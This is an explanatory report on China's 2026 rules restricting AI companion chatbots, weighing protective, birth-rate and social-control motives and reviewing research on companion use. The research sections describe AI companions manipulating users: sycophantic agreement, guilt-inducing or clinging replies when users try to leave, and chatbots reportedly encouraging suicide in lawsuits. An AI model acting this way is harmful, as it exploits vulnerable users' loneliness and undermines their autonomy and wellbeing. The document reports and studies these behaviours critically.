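# Birth-rate and social-control motives attributed to China's 2026 AI companion rules

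## What China restricted in July 2026, and how a government's motive can be judged

An AI companion is a chatbot with a lasting persona, which people use for friendship, romance or comfort. China's first national rules for such services took effect on 15 July 2026. Around that date, the country's biggest chatbot apps switched off the features people had used to build AI boyfriends, girlfriends, confidants and imitations of dead relatives.

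People disagree about why the government acted, though their explanations could all be true. The protective explanation is that officials wanted to prevent psychological harm and manipulation, which is broadly the government's own account. The birth-rate explanation is that they also wanted to stop AI romance from reducing marriages and births in a country whose population is shrinking. The control explanation is that they also wanted to keep human-like AI, and people's bonds with it, within limits that the Communist Party sets.

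### Who uses AI companions in China

Chinese users have modelled virtual lovers on television characters, recreated dead relatives with custom voices, and confided in the same chatbot for years, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. It also describes Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer who used AI more lightly. She had moved to Chengdu for her first job, knew nobody her own age there, and wanted someone patient to talk to.

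Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* cites an industry estimate that the AI companion market was worth 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in 2025, and a forecast of more than 120 billion yuan by 2027, with users aged 18 to 24 making up about 65 percent. If the forecast is roughly right, most of the business comes from young adults.

Officials and state media talk more about children. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey of over 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center. More than 60 percent had used AI, and more than 20 percent said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. The survey covered AI in general, so it is weak evidence of how many children have an AI companion. Older people are another potential market. China has 323 million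 people aged 60 or over, and more than half of the elderly live in homes their children have left.

### The rules and their limits

The rules are the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services (the Measures). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, led the drafting. It published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026, as Sixth Tone reported. The final text was published on 10 April and came into force on 15 July.

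Four other agencies issued the final text jointly with the CAC. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, names them:

- the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police
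- the State Administration for Market Regulation

Article 2 applies the Measures to AI services for the public in China that imitate a natural person's personality, ways of thinking and style of communication, and that provide lasting emotional interaction. This interaction includes care, companionship and support through text, images, audio or video. The word "lasting" narrows the draft's definition, which required only "emotional interaction".

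The Measures do not cover customer service bots, question-answering tools, work assistants, study aids or research tools, as long as the tool does not involve lasting emotional interaction. This condition is plain in the full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A study bot that becomes a pupil's confidant could therefore come under the Measures, though exactly when that would happen is uncertain. Just Security finds the phrase unclear and notes that providers have to make much of the judgment themselves.

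Article 14 bars providers from offering minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or other virtual intimate relationships. For other kinds of companion, a child under 14 needs a parent's or guardian's consent. The Measures contain no such ban for adults. A company may still sell a 24-year-old woman an AI boyfriend, but it must not induce emotional dependence, meaning a reliance strong enough to harm her or her relationships with people.

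The fines in Article 30 are trivial for a company the size of ByteDance or Alibaba, so the more serious penalty is an order to stop the service. Regulators first apply whatever other law covers the violation, such as China's personal information law. If no other law does, they can warn or publicly criticise the company, order it to correct the fault by a deadline, and require it to suspend new registrations. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers people's life or health and causes actual harm.

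### What the companies switched off

Tencent acted first, removing the companion feature from its Yuanbao assistant on 30 June. On 3 July, ByteDance told Doubao users that its agent feature, which let people make their own characters, would close on 15 July. Users had until 15 October to save their data before it was permanently deleted. Alibaba issued its notice for Qwen on 4 July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that Qwen's human-like and user-made agents were due to shut down on 10 July and its remaining agent functions by 15 July, whereas Sixth Tone gives 15 July for the companion service itself.

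In March 2026, Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users and Qwen had around 166 million, according to a Just Security article. Those totals include everyone who opened the apps for any purpose. The article's only figure for people who had formed relationships with a custom persona is "millions".

The Measures banned virtual partners only for minors, but companies also withdrew them from adults on some apps, with six to twelve days' notice in the cases of Qwen and Doubao. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which is designed for chatting with personas. The operators of several other chatbots reported an influx of people leaving Doubao and Qwen, and began to require identity checks. Coverage abroad often described the Measures as a ban. *China Bans AI Companion Bots, Millions Bid Farewell to Virtual Partners* (Curl, 2026) ran in the New York Sun the day after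 they took effect, and the headline of Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) attributes the "overnight" deletion of people's AI boyfriends to Beijing. Both headlines are wrong in a way that affects the argument about motive.

### Purpose, motive and effect

Much of the dispute runs together three things that need separate treatment.

The stated purpose is the aim that officials give in public, both in the rules and in their remarks. Article 1 lists the healthy development of these services, national security and the public interest, and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. A CAC official repeated those aims on 10 April. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the official's concerns included harm to minors, online information security, people's health and safety, and deeper ethical problems. These aims and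 concerns are much broader than mental health. Because Article 1 includes national security, the control explanation partly overlaps with an aim the government has already declared. Neither Article 1 nor the official's reported remarks mention marriage or births.

A motive is a consideration that led officials to act, whether or not they stated it. It often matches the stated purpose. A regulator that announces a concern about children may simply be concerned about children, although people who distrust a government tend to assume its official reasons are false.

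The effect that upset people, the loss of adult companions on the largest apps, resulted from decisions by companies. ByteDance attributed the closure to "product adjustment" in its notice. In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), veteran internet commentator Liu Dingding said the companies probably had several reasons, including compliance and a wish to spend less on products with limited commercial prospects. Part of the loss may therefore reflect over-compliance, where a company removes more than the rules require in order to avoid legal risk, and part may reflect ordinary cost-cutting.

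Officials may still have foreseen that adults would lose their AI partners, and some may have been pleased. But showing that officials wanted this result requires further evidence, because the companies also played a part in it.

### What can count as evidence of a motive

The best evidence of motive would be internal records, such as minutes, memoranda and correspondence between the agencies. Chinese ministries rarely publish these, so people have to infer motives from what is visible. An observation supports a motive only to the extent that it would have been less likely without that motive.

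Suppose, to use invented numbers, that officials worried about births would have written a certain clause with probability 0.8, and that the same probability applied to officials who gave births no thought. Finding the clause in the Measures would then leave the odds of a birth-rate motive unchanged. If the second probability were 0.2, finding the clause would multiply those odds by four. Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely for the CAC, but asking for both rules out many bad arguments, because most people ask only for the first.

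**Official statements** show what a government is prepared to defend in public. They are weak evidence that it had no other aims, since officials have every reason to leave out an embarrassing one. The less embarrassing an aim would be, the more their silence counts as evidence against it. China's government openly encourages people to have children, so it had less need to hide a worry about births than, say, a favour to a particular company. Its silence about births therefore counts somewhat against the birth-rate explanation, though officials could still have expected ridicule. The subheading of China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (November 2026) presents the rules as a balance between social benefits and the risks of overreliance. By then the closures had already provoked many complaints, and an account that state media give after a controversy may be a defence as much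 as an explanation.

**The legal text** is stronger evidence, because it binds companies and five agencies had to agree on it. But a single clause can serve several ends. Article 10, for example, bars providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact. Both a psychologist worried about loneliness and a demographer worried about marriage would want that clause, so it provides little evidence for one motive over the other.

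**Changes between drafts** show what officials were willing to give up or add once others had seen their work. The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this striking and logistically complicated, and cited legal scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger's sudden arrival in a private conversation could make matters worse. The final text drops the human takeover but requires providers to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* notes that the final text also added provisions supporting innovation, which the draft largely lacked. Such revisions are good evidence that someone weighed practicality and industry's interests, but much weaker evidence of who did so or what else they had in mind.

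Exemptions can be the most informative part of a rule, because each motive predicts different ones. Officials mainly concerned with births would have had most reason to restrict romance for people in their twenties, whom Article 14 exempts, while officials mainly concerned with vulnerable users would have started with children, as these officials did. Supporters of the birth-rate explanation can reply that habits form early and that a government can count on nervous companies to go further than the law requires. They still have to account for the adult exemption, which needs little further explanation if the motive was protection. The rules do not forbid adult romance, but they also do not include it among the uses Article 6 encourages, which are cultural communication, childcare, company for the elderly and support for particular groups.

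**Enforcement** shows which violations officials think are worth their time, and it is harder to fake than a press release. If a regulator punished conversational homework helpers and ignored romance apps, that would be evidence of its motive, as would the reverse. Sixth Tone reported that in June 2025, before the Measures, the Shanghai branch of the internet regulator summoned the makers of Zhumengdao, an AI chat app, over vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors. A company's decision to close a feature in advance should not be counted as enforcement.

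**Outsiders' inference** is the weakest kind of evidence, and it has produced most of the headlines. *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Compton, 2026) links the two subjects in its title with "as", which means only that they happened at the same time. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the government had "a strong incentive" to tighten the rules, given the psychological risks seen in the United States. Her informed judgment points towards the protective explanation, but it doesn't show that officials acted on that incentive. Song Wenxin, the designer in Chengdu, shares a suspicion common among Chinese users that the policy of encouraging births was one factor. Her view is good evidence of how people read their government, but it cannot establish the officials' motives because she has no access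 to them.

The government's motive is harder to judge because several departments share responsibility for the rules. Article 4 has the CAC coordinate overall while each of the other departments supervises within its own remit, and a police ministry and an economic planning commission usually have different concerns. Some officials also wanted more AI companions while others were preparing to restrain them. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) quotes a 2025 call by the State Council, China's cabinet, for faster development of AI applications, including the "companion type".

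So the Measures may not have a single motive. It makes more sense to ask whether they would have been different without each proposed motive. An official at one of the five agencies could have sincerely worried about the birth rate and mentioned it in a meeting without changing any clause.

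## The official reason: preventing dependence, manipulation and self-harm

Most of the duties in the Measures fit well with the official aim of protecting users. A few would also suit a government that wanted more marriages, and the argument about motive depends largely on those few.

### What providers must do

Article 1, the statement of purpose, doesn't mention dependence, mental health, suicide or births. In City-Yuwa's translation, the laws it cites as its basis concern cybersecurity, data security, personal information and the protection of minors online, and the list is open-ended. The draft, as published on the news site Huanqiu, also cited the Civil Code. That code covers contracts, privacy and compensation for injury as well as marriage, so its removal is weak evidence about whether anyone had marriage in mind. Evidence of a protective purpose has to come from the specific duties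 in the rules.

The most demanding duties concern suicide and self-harm. Article 8(2) bars providers from generating content that encourages, glorifies or hints at either, and from verbal abuse that damages a user's dignity or mental health. Under Article 13, if a user shows extreme mood swings, the companion must promptly produce calming content and encourage them to seek help. If a user's life is clearly in danger, for instance during a suicide attempt, the provider must step in with assistance and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 requires providers to collect these contacts at registration.

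Article 13 applies the same emergency procedure to a user suffering a major financial loss. The drafters may have been thinking of fraud against older people, since the draft had a separate provision on risks to their property. A wish for more births does not explain these provisions.

Article 8(5) matters most to the dispute. It concerns excessive catering to users, which AI researchers call sycophancy, meaning a chatbot's habit of agreeing with people and telling them what they want to hear. The harm is emotional dependence or addiction, and damage to the user's real relationships. The translations differ on how these elements connect. City-Yuwa's Japanese reads as a chain in which the provider caters too much, this induces dependence, and the user's relationships suffer. The English version in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction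 Services Take Effect* (2026) joins the elements with "or", so any one of them would be a violation.

Suppose a woman depends heavily on her AI boyfriend but sees her friends as often as before. The company has probably not broken Article 8(5) under the first reading but may have under the second, so a cautious company lawyer would plan for the second.

Article 10 requires providers to be able to warn users about over-dependence, guide them on emotional boundaries, and protect their privacy and mental health. It also bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce addiction. The ban applies to goals, which few companies put in writing, so a regulator would have to infer them from marketing, design choices or internal targets for time spent in the app.

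Article 18 sets more concrete requirements. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and not a person. When a provider notices signs of over-dependence or addiction, it must remind the user, with a pop-up or something equally prominent, that the content comes from an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind the user to keep an eye on the time. The draft was slightly firmer, since its two-hour message would have told users to pause. Neither version limits how long an adult may continue. Because a user can close the pop-up and go back to her AI boyfriend, Article 18 is a weak tool for ending AI romance, but a reasonable one for keeping users aware of what they are doing.

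The remaining two provisions target pressure on the user. Article 8(6) bars psychological manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions and harms their lawful rights. This would cover a companion that played on a lonely man's fear of abandonment to sell him a subscription. Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, and forbids it from prolonging the conversation to keep them there.

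The exit rule targets companion apps that, as a commercial tactic, respond to a goodbye with guilt or emotional pressure. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin Yanyan, 2026), a comparison of Chinese and American rules by a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, cites Harvard Business School research on the practice. Xin expected the rule to curb it considerably.

### How officials and state media explained the rules

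In Jiang's report, the concerns that the CAC official listed on 10 April did not include emotional dependence. The agency did say that the rules strengthened protection for users, "especially minors and the elderly". Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), published the same day, mentioned minors in its headline. China Daily's *Policy Digest 2026-04-15* (2026) attributed much the same concerns as the official had listed to all five departments.

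By July, state media had shifted their emphasis to emotional dependence. On the day the Measures took effect, Xinhua described them as "aimed at curbing emotional dependency" on companion bots. The April text already banned inducing dependence, and the December draft had barred companies from making dependence a design goal, so this was not a new reason added after adults started complaining.

People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, reported in April on harm from AI companions to people's mental health and real-life relationships, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune. The report came three months before the closures, when adults lost their companions.

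The experts Xinhua quoted in July gave similar reasons. Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan, said that children and older adults become attached to AI more easily because it is always available, endlessly patient and compliant. Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar in Beijing, wanted systems to remind confused users that they were talking to a machine and encourage them to spend more time with friends and family. Zhang Jiyu of Renmin University defended the graded response in Article 13, with supportive replies for ordinary risks and alerts to designated contacts for serious ones.

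Chen Liang, who heads a school of AI and law in Chongqing, expected the rules to push companies away from business models that maximise immersion and "stickiness", the industry's word for keeping users in an app, and towards healthier products. Xinhua, Economic Information Daily and Science and Technology Daily published his remark in nearly the same form, the last of them in Chen Chunyou's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). The three reports give only one professor's opinion, and state media were unlikely to choose professors who thought the government had a hidden agenda.

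Xinhua's July report also contains the reason closest to the birth-rate explanation. Unnamed experts warned that long immersion in conflict-free conversation with AI could weaken people's ability to handle real relationships, which might lead to a broader decline in social connection. People who can't handle real relationships are presumably less likely to marry, but the experts mentioned neither marriage nor children. Their warning makes sense without them, because loneliness is itself harmful.

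Xin gave a fuller version of the protective case in August, in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). Xin argues that the risk begins when people tell a companion their preferences and then their innermost thoughts, which gives a company valuable private data. The system learns where they are emotionally vulnerable and can use this to prolong conversations and influence decisions. People who were already lonely or anxious may then withdraw from friends who would have contradicted them, and in the worst cases harm themselves. The Measures contain a duty that corresponds to each step, from the privacy provisions to Article 13. Because Xin is an outside scholar, this match shows that the rules make sense as protection, but only suggests that the drafters reasoned the same way.

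段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun, list three other sets of rules from the same weeks: measures on ethics review of AI from ten departments, standards for humanoid robots, and draft rules on digital humans (computer-generated people). They see a common worry about how human-like AI can influence people, in conversation, on a screen or in a physical body. If they are right, the companion rules belong to a programme that would make sense even without romantic attachment to chatbots.

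### The gaming rules and the 2025 safety framework

China had regulated technology habits long before AI companions. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, cite strict limits on minors' video game time, the ban on phones during school and the "minor mode" that mobile internet providers must offer parents. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI also called for action against addiction, but the call was vague and had no follow-up. They see the companion rules as the first real application of these tools to AI.

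The rules most resemble earlier anti-addiction measures in Article 14, which requires a minor mode with time limits and parental controls. A regulator that already has such measures needs no further motive to apply them to another product that absorbs teenagers. But the gaming limits apply only to minors, while Articles 8, 10 and 18 also protect adults, so something else must explain that wider coverage.

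The draft may partly reflect the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a catalogue of AI risks and suggested responses. TC260, the CAC's technical standards committee, released it on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The framework does not bind companies, but it shows what people close to the regulator were worried about three months before the draft. China Daily quoted a passage warning that human-like products "can lead users to form emotional dependence", which then shapes their behaviour and creates social and ethical risks. The passage refers to users in general, not only children. Singer and Sheehan see the draft as acting on these concerns.

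In a separate passage, the same framework describes AI as upending conventional views on "employment, childbirth, and education" and so challenging the traditional social order. This is evidence for the birth-rate explanation, because it shows that the CAC's own standards committee had connected AI with attitudes to having children.

This is a small point, though. The passage is about AI's general effects on industry and production, and it lists childbirth among other things without linking it to companions. The first version of the framework, released in 2024, already mentioned changing views on "employment, fertility, and education", as a Carnegie Endowment commentary from October 2025 shows. The committee therefore raised births first and added the warning about dependence on human-like AI later, apparently for other reasons.

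### The American suicide cases

Singer and Sheehan trace the later worry about dependence to the United States. After a Florida teenager died by suicide, his mother sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters. She alleged that her son had become deeply attached to a character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. China had not had a similarly publicized incident, but Singer and Sheehan say that people in Chinese policy circles frequently cited the case, and that this attention led TC260 to put dependence into its framework.

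This account supports the protective explanation with a dated sequence of events. A death abroad led to discussion in China, which led to a warning from the regulator's standards committee in September 2025, and draft rules followed in December. Singer and Sheehan study Chinese AI policy professionally and draw on Chinese-language sources and fieldwork, so their account deserves more weight than a guess based on a headline. However, they are outsiders reconstructing what happened, and their account doesn't exclude a second motive that left less evidence.

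Chinese writers support parts of it. Xin writes that the Florida case prompted ethical reflection and calls for regulation around the world, and also recounts the 2023 death of a Belgian man whose chatbot encouraged him to sacrifice himself for the climate. In *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined the complaints in the Florida case and in Raine v. OpenAI, in which a Californian family says that ChatGPT played a role in their teenage son's suicide. Their report came out in July 2026, too late to influence the Measures, but it shows how closely Chinese researchers follow American lawsuits.

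CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* also gives a Chinese teenager's chatbot addiction and self-harm as background to the draft. 贾 and 龙 (2026), two lawyers at Han Kun, wrote in a commentary on the draft that extreme incidents had sped up the government's demand for regulation. They relied on media reports, so their comment adds little independent evidence.

Yolanda Ma, an expert on AI governance and a fellow with ERA, a non-profit research programme in Britain, thinks the American deaths may have been enough to prompt the rules. She told the Associated Press that China has a tradition of paternalistic rules meant to prevent problems, and gave the US suicides as an example. This would explain why Beijing acted without a famous case of its own. Ma also saw the rules as an attempt to balance the interests of companies, users and the guardians of minors. Angela Zhang,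 the law professor who spoke of the government's "strong incentive" to act, doubts that the rules will do much to stop the development of companion services, because companies are already working on alternatives. If she is right, the rules would be a poor way for the government to eliminate AI romance.

### Similar laws in California and New York

New York and California passed AI companion laws before China published its draft rules. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. California's governor signed Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Neither state has a campaign to raise births comparable to China's.

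The New York and California laws both address suicide risk. New York State Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) bans operating an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Another section, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. California Legislature's *CA SB243*, as enacted, requires a similar referral and makes companies publish their protocols. Its three-hour break reminder applies only to users whom the company knows to be minors, a limit that comparisons with China's two-hour rule sometimes miss.

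| | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Calm the user, intervene in a crisis, contact a guardian or emergency contact | Prevent harmful content, refer the user to crisis services | Detect the risk, refer the user to crisis services |
| Notice that the companion is an AI | All users | Known minors, and others if a reasonable person would be misled | All users |
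| Reminder about time | All users, every two hours | Known minors, every three hours | None |
| Virtual partners for minors | Ban | No ban, but limits on sexual content | No rule |
| Inducing dependence | Ban, whatever the user's age | No rule | No rule |
| Replacing social contact | Ban on making it a goal | No rule | No rule |
| Main enforcement | Regulators | Lawsuits by people who suffer harm | State attorney general |

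Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who translated the Chinese rules, noticed that parts of them seem to closely mirror the California law, according to ChinaTechNews' *China can ban AI boyfriends. It can’t make men listen* (2026). The definitions, for example, are similar. California's, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, covers systems with "anthropomorphic features" that can meet a user's social needs and "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". China's final text refers to a human-like personality and lasting emotional interaction. Singer and Sheehan suspect that the similarities are not a coincidence, since Chinese AI policy people follow American regulation closely and often adapt what they find useful. The Chinese draft came out less than three months after California's governor signed SB 243, so its drafters could have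 drawn on the California law.

California and New York show that a government can want crisis referrals, AI notices and break reminders to protect users, without considering birth rates. The same clauses in the Measures therefore aren't evidence of a birth-rate motive. They aren't evidence against one either, because Chinese officials worried about births might have borrowed foreign rules for that reason.

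Other American states have since gone somewhat further for children. According to Just Security, laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect in January 2027 restrict manipulative tactics aimed at minors, such as reward loops and messages in which the chatbot pretends to feel abandoned. Articles 8 and 19 of the Chinese rules forbid similar tactics, but they protect adults too.

### Where China went further

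Just Security finds China's approach broader than the American one because the Measures treat lasting emotional interaction as a separate product category, recognise emotional dependence as a risk at any age, and require a safety assessment before launch. The concern for adults seems the easiest part to attribute to another motive, since adults are the people who marry and have children.

But California's legislators tried to do something similar. The July 2025 version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary. The clause covered all users, not just minors. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) described the bill as a response to "emotional manipulation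 risks". A coalition that included the technology trade group TechNet opposed the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government intervention. Legislators removed the clause before the bill passed.

Xin and colleagues argue that American law makes such rules hard to write for adults. Lawmakers agree more readily on protecting minors, while broader rules run into industry lobbying and constitutional free-speech challenges. Chinese regulators face no comparable constitutional obstacle, and they listen to industry but don't need its consent. Much of the difference in how the two countries treat adult dependence may therefore come from what each government could do rather than what it wanted.

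That reply doesn't cover relationships. Even in its stronger form, the California bill was about engagement and manipulation, with no equivalent of the Chinese rules against damaging users' real relationships or aiming to replace social contact. Xin gives a cultural and political explanation, in which American law treats the user as an individual who can choose, while the Chinese rules treat the user as a member of a family and a society, whose ties to other people deserve protection in themselves. That view is much older than China's worries about its birth rate and could easily have led to Article 10 without them. It could also have made the article more attractive to an official who had those worries.

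The required safety assessments offer limited evidence about the motive for the rules. Article 23 requires companies to report how many people use a service, for how long and at what ages, and how they identify and handle crises. As Just Security notes, there is no separate category for emotional dependence. This is odd if dependence was the main concern, although hours of use are a rough substitute. The listed items also omit users' sex, marital status and how many have a romantic AI companion, which officials would have needed to find out whether AI boyfriends were reducing marriages in China.

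## What research shows about harm and manipulation by AI companions

The protective explanation for the rules would be weak if the harms that officials named were imaginary or trivial. Researchers have tested three claims about these harms that people often confuse. There is strong evidence that some companion apps manipulate their users. Several surveys have also found that heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier and have lower well-being, though the link is modest. The evidence is mixed for the most important claim, that using a companion makes people worse off.

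Much of the research is also very recent. A study published after the final text of the Measures came out on 10 April 2026 can show that officials had reason to worry, but it can't have prompted their concern.

### From an agreeable reply to withdrawal from people

The theory behind the worry is similar to the path that Xin, the Fudan researcher, described, in which confiding in a companion leads to longer conversations and withdrawal from friends. The theory starts earlier, with a companion that is available at any hour, never gets bored and rarely disagrees, so the user feels understood and begins to confide. It is also circular, because friends come to seem like hard work and the user, now lonelier, returns to the companion. Xin borrows the term "emotional solipsism" for the end of this path, where nobody is left to correct the user's views.

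There is good evidence that people prefer chatbots that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 American adults try three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Asked which they most wanted to keep using, 54.6 percent chose the agreeable one. These participants tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

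Whether confiding in a chatbot leads to dependence is less certain. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of harm in relationships with AI companions, participants expressed dependence after telling a chatbot their problems and receiving support. One felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else, but that person may have been isolated long before using the chatbot.

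In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed American users of Character.AI for about a year. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start confided more later, but those who confided more at the start were not using them significantly more a year later. Habit may therefore come before intimacy, which would make time spent a better warning sign than what people reveal.

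### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The clearest evidence of manipulation comes from how companion apps reply when users say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six popular apps from the Google Play Store. They had an AI model play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers classified each reply, counting it as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

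PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59 percent of goodbyes, Talkie to 57 percent, Replika to 31 percent, Character.AI to 26.5 percent and Chai to 13.5 percent. Flourish, an app designed for wellness, gave none, so the behaviour is not an unavoidable product of the technology. (The study's headline average of 37 percent leaves Flourish out. With all six apps, the figure is about 31 percent.)

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a purpose-built companion and said goodbye. When the companion replied neutrally, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four cruder tactics, including pretending to grab the user's arm, kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger, rather than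 enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave.

In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated the company behind it. Needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others, but the "one more thing" line did not. Customers may therefore punish companies for the clumsy tactics but not for the most effective one, which is a fair argument for a rule.

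Still, spending an extra 80 seconds with a chatbot is not in itself an injury, and the study tested single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot rather than long relationships. The audit also couldn't establish intent. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character might cling to users because its creator made it possessive, without any company having decided that it should. Google Play doesn't operate in mainland China, so the rates may not hold for Maoxiang or other apps on the Chinese market. The paper appeared four months before the draft of the Measures, so the drafters could have read it, but there is no sign of whether they did.

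### Heavy use and poor wellbeing

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known study of heavy use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The link was strongest for dependence (a coefficient of 0.10, on a scale from 1 to 5) and weaker for loneliness (0.03, on a scale from 1 to 4).

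The researchers randomly assigned text or voice and the type of conversation, but participants decided how long to chat. People often cite this study as a randomized trial, which is true but misleading about heavy use, where it can show only a correlation. A bad month could make someone both lonelier and likely to spend more time chatting with ChatGPT. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in loneliness across the whole sample could have come from the season.

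People randomly assigned to discuss personal topics with a chatbot ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on it, than people who could discuss anything. This result fits poorly with the theory of escalating intimacy.

The link between AI companion use and wellbeing seems to vary a good deal between users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* for which a Stanford team surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users. Intense use was associated with poor wellbeing among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in, especially if they came to the platform for companionship. Intense users who took pride in their use or found it meaningful scored well on wellbeing.

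The year-long study by Zhang and colleagues, from the same Stanford group, was designed to provide better evidence about cause. Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Both links were modest. Through this route, a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with a fall in wellbeing of only about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured time with people only in the second survey, at the same time as chatbot use, so spending less time with people could have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants returned. Among those still using chatbots, just 3.6 percent described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner, so the study is weak evidence about AI boyfriends in particular.

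Loneliness and chatbot use may well increase each other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. That effect disappeared on a broader measure of social connection, where only the reverse remained, with people who felt less connected later turning to chatbots more. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn called this reverse effect "very intuitive" and the increase in isolation after chatbot use more surprising. Both researchers urge caution about strong conclusions.

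### Trials of cause and effect

To find out whether chatbots cause harm, researchers have to assign people to a particular chatbot or to none. In three large trials that did this, chatbots had clear effects on attachment, small effects on social life and almost no effect on general mental health.

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. On 100-point scales, people with the warmer versions scored about 6 points higher than people with the colder ones, both on sadness when conversations ended and on desire for AI companionship in future. People initially rated the warm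 versions 11 points more engaging, but this gap shrank to 4 points.

Some participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of developing dependence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional matters, it was one more in every 11. At the one-in-23 rate, a million users would include about 43,000 additional people who showed this pattern.

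After the month, people who used warm or cold versions did not differ in emotional health, loneliness or social connection. The trial shows that companies can design for attachment, but attachment is only a warning sign. The emotional dependence that the Measures address involves damage to the user or the user's relationships, and the trial didn't find such damage.

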